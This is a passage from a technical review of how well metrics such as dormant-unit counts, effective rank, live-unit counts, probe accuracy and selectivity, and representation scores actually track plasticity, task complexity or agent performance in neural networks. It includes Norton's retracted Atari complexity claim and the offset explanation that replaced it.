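So rank might work as an alarm for collapse, even if it is not useful as a graded measure. But in some runs the rank collapses at about the same time as performance, which leaves little time to act. An alarm set to go off at single-digit rank would also go off in the first phase of offline training, when the fall in rank does no harm. Anyone using the alarm therefore has to set its threshold separately for each training method.

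### Dormant units that are still learning

Qiu and colleagues question whether a dormant unit has stopped learning. They simulated three drones that restore communications for 20 people after a disaster. The drones shared one network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and the pattern of demand changed eight times during training. They measured each unit's dormancy and the gradient reaching its incoming weights, and they call a unit silent only if it is dormant and that gradient is very small.

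In the first layer of the network that chooses the drones' moves, about 45% of units were dormant but only about 17% had a low gradient, so at least 28 of every 45 dormant units were still receiving substantial updates. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this minimum share ranged from 50% to 90% during training. ReDo would have reset all of these units and discarded whatever they were learning.

The size of the gap depends on the thresholds. Qiu and colleagues used 0.5 for activation and 0.08 for gradient, and describe the two fractions as directly comparable because both measures share the same normalisation. A unit at 40% of the layer's average activation counts as dormant under this rule, although it is far from inactive. With a much lower activation threshold, fewer units would count as dormant, and the gap might shrink or disappear. To show that activation and gradient diverge, one would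 have to vary both thresholds or correlate the two scores unit by unit. Equal fractions alone don't establish that the two criteria pick out the same units, which is what Qiu and colleagues infer from another layer where both fractions were about 62%.

The three drones share one set of weights, so the network's plasticity is the same whichever drone's observations the researcher feeds in. The dormant share in that first layer still varied between drones, ranging from 35% to 55% over training. In the layers that choose moves, 5% to 18% of the units were dormant on some drones' observations but not on others'. Dormancy therefore depends on the choice of inputs as well as on the network.

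The proposed method, PRIME, resets only the silent units. It raised the average return (excluding the best and worst quarters of results) by 24.9% compared with the same agent without resets, and kept the share of dormant units at 10–20% instead of 40–45%. These results do not confirm that dormancy tracks plasticity, because PRIME acts on dormant units directly, so a lower count is partly built in. The comparison also used only two random seeds. With two runs per group, an irrelevant metric would separate the groups perfectly in the claimed direction 1 time in 6.

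The evaluation measures return, coverage, the number of people served, collisions and energy use. Return is better evidence of plasticity here than in offline learning, because demand keeps changing and a network that adapts poorly should earn a lower return. But return still combines how fast the drones adapt with how well they fly once they have adapted. Training copies of the network that chooses their moves on random targets would have separated the two, and would have taken very little compute because the network has only 1,184 trainable parameters.

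### When resetting dormant units produced more of them

Robine and colleagues compared methods for preserving plasticity on two long sequences of image tasks. In continual ImageNet, the network learns to tell apart a new pair of randomly chosen classes in each of thousands of tasks. In the other sequence, the network has to recognise a growing number of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, and the researchers compared its accuracy with that of a network trained from scratch on the same classes.

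ReDo is designed to remove dormant units, but on CIFAR-100 it finished with more of them than ordinary training, 62.3% against 50.0%. The difference is far larger than the variation between seeds (standard errors of 0.7 and 0.9 points). ReDo's accuracy was also below that of ordinary training, so the higher dormancy correctly reflected the treatment's failure. A method that shrinks the weights and adds noise ended with 19.5% of units dormant and did worse than networks trained from scratch. None of the remaining methods exceeded 5%.

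Of the remaining methods, one that resets little-used units roughly matched training from scratch, and one that pulls weights back toward their starting values did better, but both had few dormant units. Dormancy here separates bad cases from good ones, but it varies too little among the good methods to be much help to a designer choosing between them.

The dormancy score also misses units that fire too often. A ReLU unit that fires on every input just outputs its weighted sum, so it adds nothing that a linear network couldn't do, but its activation is large, so it isn't counted as dormant. On continual ImageNet, ReDo removed most units that never fired, but many of the others came to fire on 75% to 95% of inputs, and ReDo's accuracy was lower than that of the other methods for preserving plasticity.

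The same runs gave mixed results for rank. On continual ImageNet, ordinary training ended with an effective rank of 92, while the methods that also used batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's activations) and weight decay kept between 257 and 333. However, the two groups had different architectures, which could account for the gap. On CIFAR-100, where all the methods shared one architecture and one level of weight decay, effective rank did not order them, since six of the seven gaps between neighbouring methods were smaller than their standard errors. The tasks also differ, so architecture may not fully explain the mixed results, but Gulcehre and colleagues had already found that architecture can change rank without changing performance.

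On CIFAR-100, the methods with the most dormant units had the smallest weights, with a Spearman correlation of −0.95 across eight methods. This contradicts the usual claim that growing weights accompany lost plasticity. Robine and colleagues explain that dormant units receive no gradient, so weight decay shrinks their weights unopposed. Anyone who used small weights as a sign of plasticity in this setting would have picked ReDo or ordinary training.

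### The proposed replacements

Papers that criticise the old metrics tend to propose new ones, which need the same test. Qiu and colleagues use low gradient, together with dormancy, to decide which units to reset. Performance fell when they replaced the training gradient with a different signal, but changed little when they randomly disturbed the selected units instead of resetting them. This is good evidence that the gradient helps to select units for treatment, but not that a network with fewer silent units is more plastic, because choosing units within a network doesn't require comparing whole networks. Training error is also a nuisance factor for a count based on gradients, since gradients tend to shrink as the error falls, whether or not the network could still learn something else.

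Robine and colleagues propose the firing rate, the share of inputs on which a unit is active. They argue that rates near 50% are best because a unit that is active on half of the inputs divides them most informatively. They built a controller that shifts each unit's threshold to keep its rate in a target range. On continual ImageNet, holding ReLU units at 50% raised accuracy by 0.99 points over an otherwise identical network, with a gain on all ten task sequences. The method scored highest in four of six Atari games and tied for highest in the other two. These experiments change the firing rate itself, so they are much better evidence that it affects learning than a correlation would be.

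Robine and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that the firing rate measures plasticity. They mostly compare whole distributions of rates by eye, and a user would need a single number with a threshold. The summed entropy of the units' on–off states, a related number they compute, ranks three CIFAR-100 configurations in the same order as accuracy, but three items would match a given order by chance 1 time in 6. The 50% target also fits poorly with networks that restart from fresh weights for every task. These networks have lost no plasticity because they start afresh each time, but the method whose firing rates most resemble theirs has most of its units between 10% and 30%. The methods with rates closer to 50% were more accurate than the fresh networks, which by Robine and colleagues' reasoning indicates that they carried over useful knowledge from earlier tasks. The distance from 50%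 may partly reflect that transfer.

Lewandowski and colleagues propose counting the directions in weight space along which the loss surface curves at the start of a new task. They get this count by applying the srank formula to the matrix of second derivatives. That matrix is too large to compute for most networks, so they approximate it from the gradients of individual examples. On a network small enough for the exact calculation, the approximation was accurate for the first few tasks and somewhat less accurate later. Across four sequences of image tasks, the number of directions fell when networks lost plasticity and stayed fairly constant when they did not.

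Of the three, this replacement has come closest to the standard, since Lewandowski and colleagues compared it with measured learning both in networks that lost plasticity and in networks that kept it, including some that kept it because of regularisation. However, all four sequences are supervised tasks, and in the failing networks the metric and measured learning decline over the same period, as do many other quantities. The metric also requires data from the new task. Someone who wants to know whether an agent will cope with a change has to obtain or invent the targets first, and could then train a copy of the network on them instead.

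## Counting live units to measure how complex a game is

Researchers usually count dead or dormant units to find out whether a network has lost plasticity. In a 2026 study, Scott Norton, an independent researcher, instead took the number of live units as a measure of how complex a game is. He withdrew that conclusion later the same year after finding that he could change the number without changing the game.

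### The claim

An Atari agent's network begins with an encoder, three layers that turn the last four screens into a list of 3,136 numbers. Training usually adjusts the encoder along with the later layers. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the encoder random weights and froze them, so only the later layers could learn. The first of those layers had 64 units, and he counted a unit as live if its average activation was above 0.01.

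These agents took much longer to train than ordinary ones, but some played very well. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, one agent finished at +18.8 with three live units. Breakout agents had more live units than Pong agents, and Space Invaders agents had the most. When Norton let the encoder train too, most of the 64 units usually stayed alive regardless of the game.

Norton explained the order by the number of quantities needed to describe each game's state. Pong needs about five: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the agent's paddle. He put Breakout at about 20, because of the bricks, and Space Invaders at 40 or more. He reasoned that a random encoder has only a few directions that matter for the game. Each live unit aligns with one of them, and the other units have nothing useful to align with and become inactive. If that were right, training a network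 on a frozen random encoder and counting the live units would give an estimate of a task's complexity. He conjectured that this could also be done with biological data, such as measurements of gene activity.

To test the claim, Norton needed a measure of complexity that did not depend on the count of live units, and his own estimates were informal. As a check, he cited the labels that Anand, Racah and colleagues made for *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), using the games' source code to find the important variables in the console's memory. He reported 6 labels for Pong, 10 for Breakout and 14 for Space Invaders, and wrote that using these numbers would not change the order of the games. The published table has 35 for Breakout and 7 for Space Invaders.

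| Game | Norton's estimate of state variables | Labels in Anand and colleagues' table | Live units of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | about 5 | 6 | 1–11 |
| Freeway | 10–15 | 12 | 2–5 |
| Breakout | about 20 | 35 | 17–26 |
| Space Invaders | 40 or more | 7 | 42 |

By these labels, Space Invaders is barely more complex than Pong, although its agents kept the most units alive. Across the four games, the rank correlation between the number of labels and the number of live units is 0.4 or 0, depending on which Pong runs one uses. But the labels are not a good measure of complexity either. Breakout has so many labels because each brick has its own variable, and Anand and colleagues compiled the labels to test representations, not to rank games.

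Freeway doesn't fit Norton's own estimates, since its agents had no more live units than Pong's. He treated it as a special case because an agent that only presses "up" gets about 65% of the best possible score without looking at the screen. That left three games in the predicted order, which would happen by chance 1 time in 6.

Norton checked one nuisance factor, the width of the layer. Pong agents had 5 live units in a layer of 32, between 3 and 8 in layers of 64, and 5 and 14 in two layers of 128. The test covered only six agents, but the count did not grow in proportion to the width.

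Another check, on Pong, doesn't show that added difficulty raised the number of live units. Norton made the game less predictable by having it sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, and reported that live units rose from 1–3 to 5–11, as they should if the game had become more complex. But his appendix lists 3–8 live units for the agents trained without repeats, which overlaps the reported 5–11. The agents with only one or two live units had all trained with repeats, in a different software framework.

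### How a large offset kills units

In his later paper, Norton looked for the reason that units die, and found one that has to do with the screens. Take a set of screens, pass them through the encoder, and write the results as the rows of a table *F*. The offset is

γ(*F*) = ‖mean(*F*)‖ / √(tr cov(*F*)).

The numerator is the distance from zero to the average row. In the denominator, cov(*F*) is the covariance matrix, whose diagonal holds the variance of each column, and tr sums that diagonal. The square root therefore measures how far the rows spread around their average. A large offset means that the rows form a tight group far from zero.

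For example, suppose an encoder produces two numbers per screen, and a unit in the next layer has weights −0.6 and 0.3 and no constant term.

| Screen | Encoder's output | Unit's input sum | Output minus the average | Unit's input sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 12) | −1.2 | (−1, 0) | +0.6 |
| 2 | (10, 12) | −2.4 | (1, 0) | −0.6 |
| 3 | (9, 11) | −2.1 | (0, −1) | −0.3 |
| 4 | (9, 13) | −1.5 | (0, 1) | +0.3 |

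The average output is (9, 12), which is 15 from zero. Each column has a variance of 0.5, so the spread is 1 and the offset is 15. The unit's input sum is negative on all four screens, so a ReLU unit outputs zero on all of them. If the signs of its weights were flipped, it would be on for all four. Subtracting the average makes the offset 0, and the unit is then on for two screens and off for the other two.

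Each unit switches on or off at a boundary, which here is a line through zero. Seen from zero, the four original points lie within about 6 degrees of each other, so a line at a random angle passes between them only about 3% of the time. Half of the remaining units are on for every screen. The other half are off for every screen, so about 48% of units are dead before training starts.

Dead units get no gradient, so their boundaries do not move. The encoded points don't move either if the encoder is frozen, but in an ordinary agent the encoder keeps changing and may move them across the boundaries. When Norton trained the encoder on Pong, its offset fell from at least 23 to below 0.5, and the number of live units dropped to between 16 and 23 before recovering to 63 or 64. He did not test whether the falling offset caused the recovery.

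A separate team had already worked out the effect of this ratio at the start of training. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split a unit's input sum into a constant part, which comes from the average input, and a part that varies. A unit is dead if its constant part is so negative that the varying part never lifts the sum above zero. For random weights, the share of such units is about

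Φ(−*C*/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *C* depends on how many inputs one checks (about 4.26 for 100,000). In 454 combinations of model and layer, from models of language, images, proteins and genomes, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of units that were dead in this way.

Norton measured median offsets of 27.54 in Pong, 2.90 in Breakout and 1.34 in Space Invaders. Pong has a bright background and little movement, while Space Invaders has a dark background and many moving objects. A random encoder leaves the offset of the screens roughly unchanged. With these offsets, the formula gives 44% of units dead at the start in Pong, 7% in Breakout and less than 0.1% in Space Invaders. Pong had the largest offset, but Norton had also called it the simplest game, so the order of the games could not show whether complexity or offset had determined the count.

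The formula can't account for all the dead units, however. The fraction it gives never exceeds one half, because a random unit is as likely to start on the positive side as the negative. Pong agents ended with about 60 of their 64 units dead, so others must have died during training. Norton suggests that large training steps kill them. Adam, the optimiser he used, changes each weight by at most about the learning rate in one step, here 0.00025. If the changes to all 3,136 weights of a unit push its input sum the same way, and the inputs are about 1 in size, the sum moves by about 0.00025 × 3,136, or 0.78. In the next layer, where each unit has 64 inputs, it moves by only 0.016. Norton considers the evidence for this second cause weaker, and did not test whether a large offset makes large steps more harmful.

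### The same game with a different count

To test whether the count depended on the offset, Norton changed the offset and kept the game the same. For each of six random encoders, he trained an agent on Pong twice, once on the ordinary screens and once with the average screen subtracted from every screen. Subtracting the same image from every screen removes no information about the ball or the paddles. He counted a unit as live if its input sum was positive on at least 1% of a saved set of screens, and he decided in advance what would count as an effect.

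| Game | Change | Offset | Live units of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | None | 22.94–32.56 | 3–6 |
| Pong | Average screen subtracted | 0.691–0.764 | 59–63 |
| Breakout | None | 2.787–3.061 | 15–21 |
| Breakout | Offset raised | 3.13 | Median 11 |
| Space Invaders | None | about 1.3 | 37 or more |
| Space Invaders | Offset raised | 3.13 | Median 12 |

(The Breakout figures use the earlier rule of an average activation above 0.01, which gave the same counts as the 1% rule for these agents.)

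The change in Pong is enough to refute the earlier reading, because the count of live units went from nearly none to nearly all of them while the game's complexity stayed the same. When the average screen was subtracted in both games, the order of their counts reversed. Breakout agents ended with 30 to 37 live units, about half as many as Pong agents, although Breakout is the more complex game by both measures in the first table. Breakout's remaining offset was several times larger than Pong's.

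In the last four rows, Space Invaders agents kept at least 37 units alive on ordinary screens, and Breakout agents kept at most 21. When Norton raised the offset to 3.13 in both games, the medians were 12 and 11, so the gap almost disappeared. There were only three Space Invaders agents at that offset, too few to rule out a modest difference between the games.

Subtracting the average changes the encoder's input, so Norton also altered the offset after the encoder, by adding the same list of 3,136 numbers to its output for every screen. Lowering the offset this way left 56 to 63 units alive in Pong, and raising it left 2 or 3. But both methods also changed the size of the layer's inputs, and larger inputs also let a training step move a unit's input sum further. The Atari experiments can't separate the effects of offset and input size. This leaves it unclear why the units die, but it doesn't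 undermine the correction, because input size isn't a measure of the game's complexity either.

Norton came closer to separating them in sparse autoencoders trained on the language model GPT-2, where he kept input size fixed. The median share of dead units was 0.2% at the natural offset, 23% at twice that, 84% at four times and 99% at eight times. Keeping the size fixed also shrank the varying part of the inputs, which made the penalty for using many units relatively stronger. When he repeated the experiment with a matched penalty and with no penalty, the share of dead units still rose overall, though not at every step.

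The later paper is a single-author preprint covering three games, and most of its comparisons between agents use one run per encoder in each setting. Small differences between agents are therefore weak evidence, but in Pong the closest ordinary and centred agents were 53 units apart, far more than the 7 that separated repeated runs in Breakout. Norton also reports results that missed his criteria. In Breakout, for instance, he had required a rank correlation of −0.8 or lower between offset and live units, and got −0.75. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the offset's effect much better than its exact form.

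### Whether the agent uses its live units

A count of live units is of little interest if the agent plays just as well without them. Norton uses a "silencing check" to test whether the agent depends on them. He sets the live units' outputs to zero and lets the trained agent play again. Its score should fall to a low level he fixed beforehand. When he silences the other units instead, the score should stay close to the original.

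Norton had used an earlier form of this check in the first study. In Pong, silencing the live units always brought the score down to −21, the lowest possible score, even in agents with 64 live units, where silencing them all cuts off the later layers from the screen. At the earliest stage he tested, two of the three agents he followed through training were already scoring −21, so silencing could not have lowered their scores. He nevertheless took these results as evidence that the agents depended on a few units from early in training.

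The check was more useful in Freeway. In two of the three agents trained with one software framework, silencing the live units reduced the score to zero. Silencing them barely changed the score in the third agent or in any of the three agents trained with another framework. One of these four agents had no live units and still scored 21.1 by pressing "up" regardless of what was on the screen. The count alone could not show which agents used the screen.

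In the later paper, the check passed in the first Breakout experiments and only just passed in Space Invaders. It failed at one offset level in a follow-up on Breakout, in an older experiment with a trained encoder, and in an experiment on the layer's width. Norton did not run the check on the Pong agents that went from 3–6 live units to 59–63. Many of the extra units may do little for those agents. They had only 38 to 53 live units by the older rule, which requires a large enough average output.

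### Harder tasks

The offset changes the count, but the task may affect it too. Norton tested this in image classifiers with frozen random encoders, where he could make the task harder while keeping the pictures, or at least the offset, the same.

With a softmax output layer, which gives each class a probability, harder tasks left fewer units alive. In the cleanest of three tests, the network sorted four classes into two groups, using either an easier or a harder grouping. The pictures, encoder and starting weights were identical, and the harder grouping left fewer live units in all 15 pairs. The difference did not appear when a constant was added to the encoder's biases. The other two tests, one with wrong labels and one with harder pictures, also tended to show fewer live units on harder tasks, but the evidence on wrong labels came from an exploratory follow-up.

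One test does fit the earlier view. Norton replaced the softmax with eight output units and trained them to produce a fixed random target for each class. As the number of classes rose from 2 to 32, the median number of live units rose from 10 to 50 while the offset stayed level. In another test, where each image was a sum of several patterns, adding patterns raised the count in only one of four variants.

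Norton doesn't know why the direction depends on the output layer. The classifier tests give little guidance for games, because an Atari agent has both kinds of output, a softmax over its possible actions and an estimate of future reward. He also trained Breakout agents with and without repeated actions, which were supposed to make the game harder. The repeats lowered the training score in only four of six pairs, and he had required five as evidence that the difficulty had changed. The experiment therefore could not show how difficulty affects the number of live units.

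### More live units without better scores

To keep more units alive, Norton divided the learning rate of the first trained layer by 49, the ratio of 3,136 inputs to 64. In Breakout, 36 to 46 units stayed alive, compared with 9 to 26 at the usual rate, but these agents' average scores during training were lower than those of every run at the usual rate.

The smaller learning rate may itself slow down what the layer learns, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the extra units. Scores would fall even if those units helped, as long as the slower learning did more harm. Norton did not tune the reduced rate and ran each encoder only once. In Pong, the same change raised the number of live units from 3–6 to 34–41, and none of those agents reached a score of 0 within 50 million steps. Five of the six agents at the usual rate didn't reach it either, so we can't learn much from the Pong scores.

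Subtracting the average screen gives better evidence because it raises the number of live units without changing the learning rate. In Breakout, it increased the number of live units, and the agents reached a score of 10 three to five times sooner. However, their average scores over the whole run changed by less than the variation between repeated runs of a single encoder. In Pong, every agent reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps with the subtraction, while none did in 50 million steps without it. Even in Pong, the subtraction changed both the offset and the number of live units, so either could have made the difference.

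Some of Norton's other results suggest that the number of live units does matter for learning. In his first study, three Pong agents with 5, 7 and 11 live units scored about +14, +18 and +19. He also trained 420 small networks, with layers of 24 to 128 units, on 600 images of handwritten digits. The logarithm of the number of live units accounted for 69% of the variation in their error on new images, compared with 59% for the logarithm of the layer's width.

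## Testing probes and representation scores against controls

Norton's silencing check tested whether an agent depended on its live units. Researchers who use probes need a similar check, because a probe can find a property in a layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use that property. They must also rule out that the probe learned the property by itself, and that the property was as easy to read before the network was trained.

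### Training a linear probe

A linear probe predicts the ball's direction from the 512 activations **h** in the paddle-playing agent's layer. It has a vector **w** of 512 weights, one for each activation, and a constant *b*. It predicts "up" when **w**·**h** + *b* is positive and "down" otherwise. For example, if a layer had two units with activations 0.9 and 0.4, and the probe had weights 2 and −1 and constant −0.5, the result would be 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the probe would predict "up". Training adjusts the weights and the constant to reduce the probe's error on labelled inputs, and leaves the network unchanged.

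Suppose the probe's accuracy on new inputs is 87.8%. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) uses the same figure and asks whether it is high or low. We can't tell from the accuracy alone. If the ball travels down in 85% of the inputs, a probe that ignores the activations and always predicts "down" is right 85% of the time. If the ball usually travels up in some parts of the screen and down in others, the probe may only have learned the ball's position.

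The network computes the layer from the screens, so any information the layer has about the ball is also in the screens. A powerful enough probe could work out the direction from the raw screens. A claim that a layer represents a property is therefore usually a claim about how easily a certain kind of probe can read that property from the layer, and testing it requires a comparison. Probing studies can support four separate claims, and each needs its own comparison.

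| Claim | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The property is decodable from the layer | The probe's accuracy on new inputs and the accuracy of always guessing the commonest label |
| The probe is selective | The same probe on the same activations, with real labels and with random ones |
| Training made the property easier to read | The same probe on the trained network, on an untrained copy and on the raw input |
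| The network uses the property | The network's behaviour before and after someone alters the property in the layer |

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes that assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Because these tags don't depend on grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and recalling its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

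Each random label has to belong to something that recurs across inputs. The researcher with the paddle game could divide the screen into 200 cells, toss a coin for each cell, and give every input the label of the cell that contains the ball. If she tossed a coin for every input instead, no probe could predict the labels of new inputs, and the control accuracy would be about 50% however much the probe could memorise.

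Suppose a linear probe and a small neural network both find the ball's real direction with 92% accuracy. On the coin-toss labels, the linear probe gets 60% and the neural network gets 88%, so their selectivities are 32 and 4 points. The neural network can memorise a label for most of the cells, so it may have reached 92% by memorising the ball's usual direction in each one. The linear probe could not have got nearly as far that way.

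Hewitt and Liang found a contrast of this kind in ELMo, a language model.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, trained with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it made no useful difference here. Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags, so a linear probe still needs a control. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with 1,000 hidden units scored slightly higher on random labels (93.0) than on real ones (92.3).

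When a probe has low selectivity, its accuracy could come from memorising the answers or from reading them from the activations, so low selectivity doesn't show that the property is missing from the layer. Belinkov also reports an argument for using the most complex probe available, on the grounds that it best estimates how much information a layer contains. That is reasonable for testing whether the information is there at all, but supporting a claim that the layer makes it easy to read requires a weak probe.

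The choice of measure can change which layer looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 versus 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps it predict the real tags and helps even more with the random ones.

### How the representation affects control accuracy

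If that explanation is right, control accuracy depends on more than the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They compared a linear probe, a probe with a hidden layer, and their own method, which places trained vectors in front of the sentence and has the model produce the tag.

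| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained copy, real tags | Untrained copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

All three methods did much worse on random tags with the untrained copy of the network than with the pretrained one, so performance on random tags depends on more than the probe's capacity to memorise. Pretraining presumably makes words easier to tell apart, which lets a probe memorise more of their tags.

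A difference in selectivity between two networks can come entirely from the control task. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 90% accuracy in both networks, but learns the control task's random tags with 50% accuracy in one and 70% in the other. Subtracting gives selectivities of 40 and 20 points, even though the probe identifies parts of speech equally well in both. Selectivity is still useful for choosing between probes on one representation. Anyone who compares layers or networks should report both accuracies, because selectivity alone doesn't show which one changed.

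The two controls also rank the methods in opposite orders. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, but on the untrained copy it barely beats guessing the most common tag (12.58%), while the other two methods do far better. Li and colleagues conclude from prompting's low accuracy on the untrained copy that it learns little of the task by itself. This is hard to reconcile with the 74.48% of random tags it learned in GPT-2, more than either probe. Prompting may fail on the untrained copy because no prompt can steer a network of random weights, however much it could learn in a trained one. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that noise in an untrained network hinders the learning.

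### What an untrained encoder already provides

Untrained networks can be strong baselines in reinforcement learning. Anand and colleagues used their labels for 22 Atari games to compare several ways of training an encoder that turns the screen into 256 numbers. They froze each encoder and trained linear probes on 35,000 screens to predict each labelled variable, such as a ball's position. The table gives average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false positives.

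| Encoder | All variables | Position of small objects | Score, clock and lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guess the commonest value) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Untrained | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE), trained to reproduce the screen | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Trained to predict the next screen | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), trained to recognise which later screen follows | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
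| ST-DIM, the proposed method, which also compares patches of consecutive screens | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Trained on the labels themselves | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The VAE seems to have learned a good deal when compared with guessing, but on average it scored no better than the untrained encoder. It scored higher in 11 games, tied in 2 and scored lower in 9. In Freeway, the VAE scored 0.01 and the untrained encoder 0.50, so training had removed information that a linear probe could previously read.

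ST-DIM passes this control. Its average is 0.54 above guessing, but an untrained encoder gets 0.30 of that. The baseline also varies a lot between variables. The untrained encoder does well on scores and clocks, while most of ST-DIM's performance on small objects comes from training. In River Raid, ST-DIM scored 0.36 and the untrained encoder 0.34. A researcher who reports that an agent's network represents a variable in a game needs the untrained score for that variable in that game, rather than an average over games.

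A low linear-probe score on an untrained encoder doesn't necessarily mean that the information is missing, because trained, nonlinear layers above the encoder can extract information that a linear probe misses. In Pong, the untrained encoder scored 0.17, little better than guessing, yet some of Norton's agents, which had such layers, learned to play Pong very well on a frozen random encoder. These results don't conflict directly, because the two encoders differ (Norton's passed 3,136 numbers to the layers above).

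Anand and colleagues also describe how a network can satisfy a training objective without learning most of what matters. The screen in Boxing shows a clock, and an encoder can do well on the CPC objective by using the clock to tell which screen follows which, while ignoring the boxers. The CPC encoder's F1 was 0.79 for the clock and between 0.04 and 0.19 for the boxers' coordinates.

Comparison with the raw input matters most when the input nearly determines the property. Suppose a probe is trained to predict where the paddle will be twenty screens later, to show that the paddle-playing agent plans ahead. High accuracy would be weak evidence of a plan, since the ball's path largely determines where any good player puts the paddle. A probe on the raw screens might do almost as well. Even if a probe on the trained network's activations did clearly better, the network might only represent the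 ball's path in a form that is easier for a probe to read. A better test would use moments when two moves are equally good, such as sending the ball left or right toward equal numbers of bricks, and check whether the probe predicts the agent's choice. If altering the activations then changed that choice, this would be evidence that the agent acts on what the probe reads.

### Groups that differ in more than the property

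A probe trained to separate two groups will use any difference between them, including differences that have nothing to do with the network. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses a case from language models. Test scores are misleading if the model saw the questions during training, so some researchers train a probe to separate texts that the model has seen from texts that it hasn't. In one widely used collection, the seen texts are older than the unseen ones, and a classifier can separate them by topic and style without using the model.

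One such probe reached an AUC of 0.70 on that collection. Its AUC was close to the chance level of 0.50 on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items, with seen and unseen items drawn from the same data set. It was 0.54 for items the model had seen once and 0.52 for items it had seen twice, although more exposure should have raised it.

To correct a probe's result, Braun estimates how well the probe separates placebo groups that differ only on the surface, and subtracts that baseline. The corrected test worked in simulations, but on real models the baseline varied widely between random splits. Its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution Braun was testing against. Including this variation raised the *p*-value of the paper's one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

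Selectivity is also a difference between two estimates and usually varies more than either. So a researcher should draw the random labels several times and report the spread, especially when two probes differ in selectivity by only a few points.

### Scores that should predict an agent's reward

Designers often measure a probe's accuracy only to predict which encoder will make a good agent. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi et al., 2021) tested such predictions on a robot finger that has to reach or push a cube. The study is also part of Dittadi's doctoral thesis, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2022).

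They trained 240 encoders on simulated pictures of the robot, froze them, and trained 11,520 agents on their output. To score an encoder, they trained small models to recover seven facts about the scene from its output: three joint angles and the cube's two coordinates, rotation and colour. One score used boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and the other used small neural networks. They then measured the agents' reward with cube colours from the agents' training, colours used only in the encoder's training, and colours used in neither. These were the results for the reaching task.

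| Score | Familiar colours | Colours new to the agent | Colours new to the encoder too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Correlated with reward | Not correlated | Not correlated |
| Small neural networks | Correlated, more strongly | Correlated | Much weaker |
| Small neural networks, trained on some colours and tested on others | Not applicable | Correlated | Correlated, more strongly |

The first two scores are meant to measure the same property on the same encoders, and a designer would have accepted either in the familiar condition. They diverge only when the colours change. Träuble and colleagues point out that the neural networks in the second score have the same architecture as the agent's decision network. The second score therefore measures what that kind of network can extract from the encoder, which is closer to what the agent needs than what boosted trees can extract.

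The third score includes the change of colour in the test. To compute it, the researcher trains the small networks on pictures with some cube colours and measures their error on pictures with other colours, ignoring their predictions of colour. The score needs labelled pictures from the new condition, but training an agent for the reaching task takes about 1,000 times as much compute as training the small networks. So Träuble and colleagues could check the score on a few hundred encoders and then offer it as a low-compute way to choose among many more.

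The correlations came mainly from the cube's position and rotation. The agent receives the joint angles directly, so an encoder that represents them well doesn't improve the agent's performance. A score averaged over all seven facts mixes the relevant ones with facts that make no difference to the agent.

Disentanglement, the degree to which each fact has its own number in the encoder's output, correlated weakly with reward on colours new to the agent. But disentangled encoders also tended to be more informative. To control for this, Träuble and colleagues predicted each agent's success from the five encoders closest to its own in neural-network score, subtracted the prediction, and correlated disentanglement with the remainder. The correlation disappeared, so disentanglement was an indirect measure of how much information the small networks could extract from the encoder's output.

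A similar check might also weaken the evidence for the third score. Half of the encoders were trained on pictures with added noise, which improved generalisation for both the small networks and the agents. Some of the correlation between score and reward may come from this difference in training. A designer who already adds noise to every encoder needs to know the correlation among only the encoders trained with noise.

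Träuble and colleagues then tested 960 reaching agents, without further training, on a real robot with a red cube. The third score again correlated with performance, most strongly when they computed it on real photographs. For a harder test with green and blue cubes, they chose 50 agents with high scores, and about 80% brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. This shows that the agents generalise, but it adds little support for the score, because they didn't run the same test on agents with low scores.

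### Testing the mechanism as well as the return

Reward can rise for reasons unrelated to the property that a method is supposed to improve. Behavioural metric learning is a family of methods for agents whose observations contain distractions, such as a video playing behind a simulated robot. The methods define a distance between two observations,

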